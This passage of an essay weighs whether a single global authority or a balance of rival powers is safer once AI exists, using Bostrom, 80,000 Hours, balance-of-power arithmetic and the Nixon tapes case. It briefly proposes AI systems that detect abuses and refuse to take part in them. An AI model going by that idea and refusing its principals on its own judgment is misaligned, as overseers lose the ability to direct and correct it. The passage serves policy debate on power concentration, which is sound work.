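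Disclosure and independent checks could help other countries notice a dangerous lead while they still had time to respond. But a promise to keep AI under human control doesn't limit how few humans have that control, so a dictator whose machines obeyed every order would be keeping the promise. None of the four announced subjects would by itself stop one country's share of power from rising, and a promise about oversight can't bind the leading country unless someone can punish it for breaking that promise.

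### The case for a single authority

Some people think a balance between rivals is more dangerous than one actor holding all the power. A sole AI developer would be under no pressure to neglect safety to stay ahead. War between great powers would end if only one remained, and fewer people would have access to the most dangerous technology. Bostrom argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if some future invention made mass destruction easy, only effective policing and strong global governance might prevent it. Separate countries find it hard to provide either, because each gains by leaving the burden to others.

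Suppose rivalry between great powers carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophic war each year, or 39 percent over a century. A person could reasonably prefer a world government with a 20 percent chance of becoming a tyranny. But the choice depends on how long the tyranny would last. Survivors of a war could rebuild, while a government with no rivals and obedient machines might be very hard to remove.

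80,000 Hours accepts that concentrated power might reduce these risks, and that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to repress anyone, but it isn't convinced that the concentration would be worth it. Regulation, treaties and better technical methods could reduce the same risks without a single ruler. The struggle to become the sole power might also make war and reckless development more likely, because losing would be so much worse. And someone willing to seize the whole world is unlikely to be a good choice to run it.

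The benign version is therefore much more plausible if it comes about by agreement. Under the constitution that took effect in 1789, the American states gave up the right to make separate treaties and coin their own money. They created one authority above themselves but divided it among Congress, the president and the courts, with elections at fixed intervals. A world government could do the same, and so preserve internally the rules and regular losses of power that rival states had imposed on one another. But when eleven American states later tried to leave, the union kept them by force in the Civil War of 1861 to 1865.

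### Who enforces the balance?

Each of these arrangements needs someone to enforce it. Papazyan's pessimistic result holds only if nobody outside the contest intervenes, but he points out that anyone who intervenes joins the contest. A government strong enough to break up the largest company is stronger than that company. An international force able to defeat any army would be the strongest army in the world, and its commander would need oversight.

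An enforcer doesn't always have to be the strongest, though. Suppose three states have 45, 40 and 15 percent of all power. The smallest can't defeat either of the others, but whichever one it joins becomes the stronger side. This works only while the smallest state's power is greater than the gap between the other two. England used this position to influence a continent with many times its population. If the shares were 60, 25 and 15 percent, the leader would be stronger even if the other two united.

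Enforcement can also come from many people who each have little power. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over tape recordings that implicated him in a cover-up. The court had no troops to enforce the order, but Nixon obeyed, and resigned about two weeks later, because he could see that Congress and much of his own party would side with the court. This worked without any one of them being stronger than the president, but it depended on many people expecting one another to refuse him.

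AI could strengthen that kind of enforcement if many separate groups had systems that detected abuses and refused to take part in them. But if one organisation supplied all the systems, it would become the enforcer, whatever the law said, because it could change their instructions.

The same problem arises between countries. An American who fears Chinese dominance may conclude that the United States has to become dominant first, and a Chinese official can make the same argument about the United States. Each would be describing a real danger and adding to it. A policy meant to prevent dominance should therefore also restrain whoever carries it out. Export controls that kept China behind would not meet that standard if nothing limited what the United States did with its lead.
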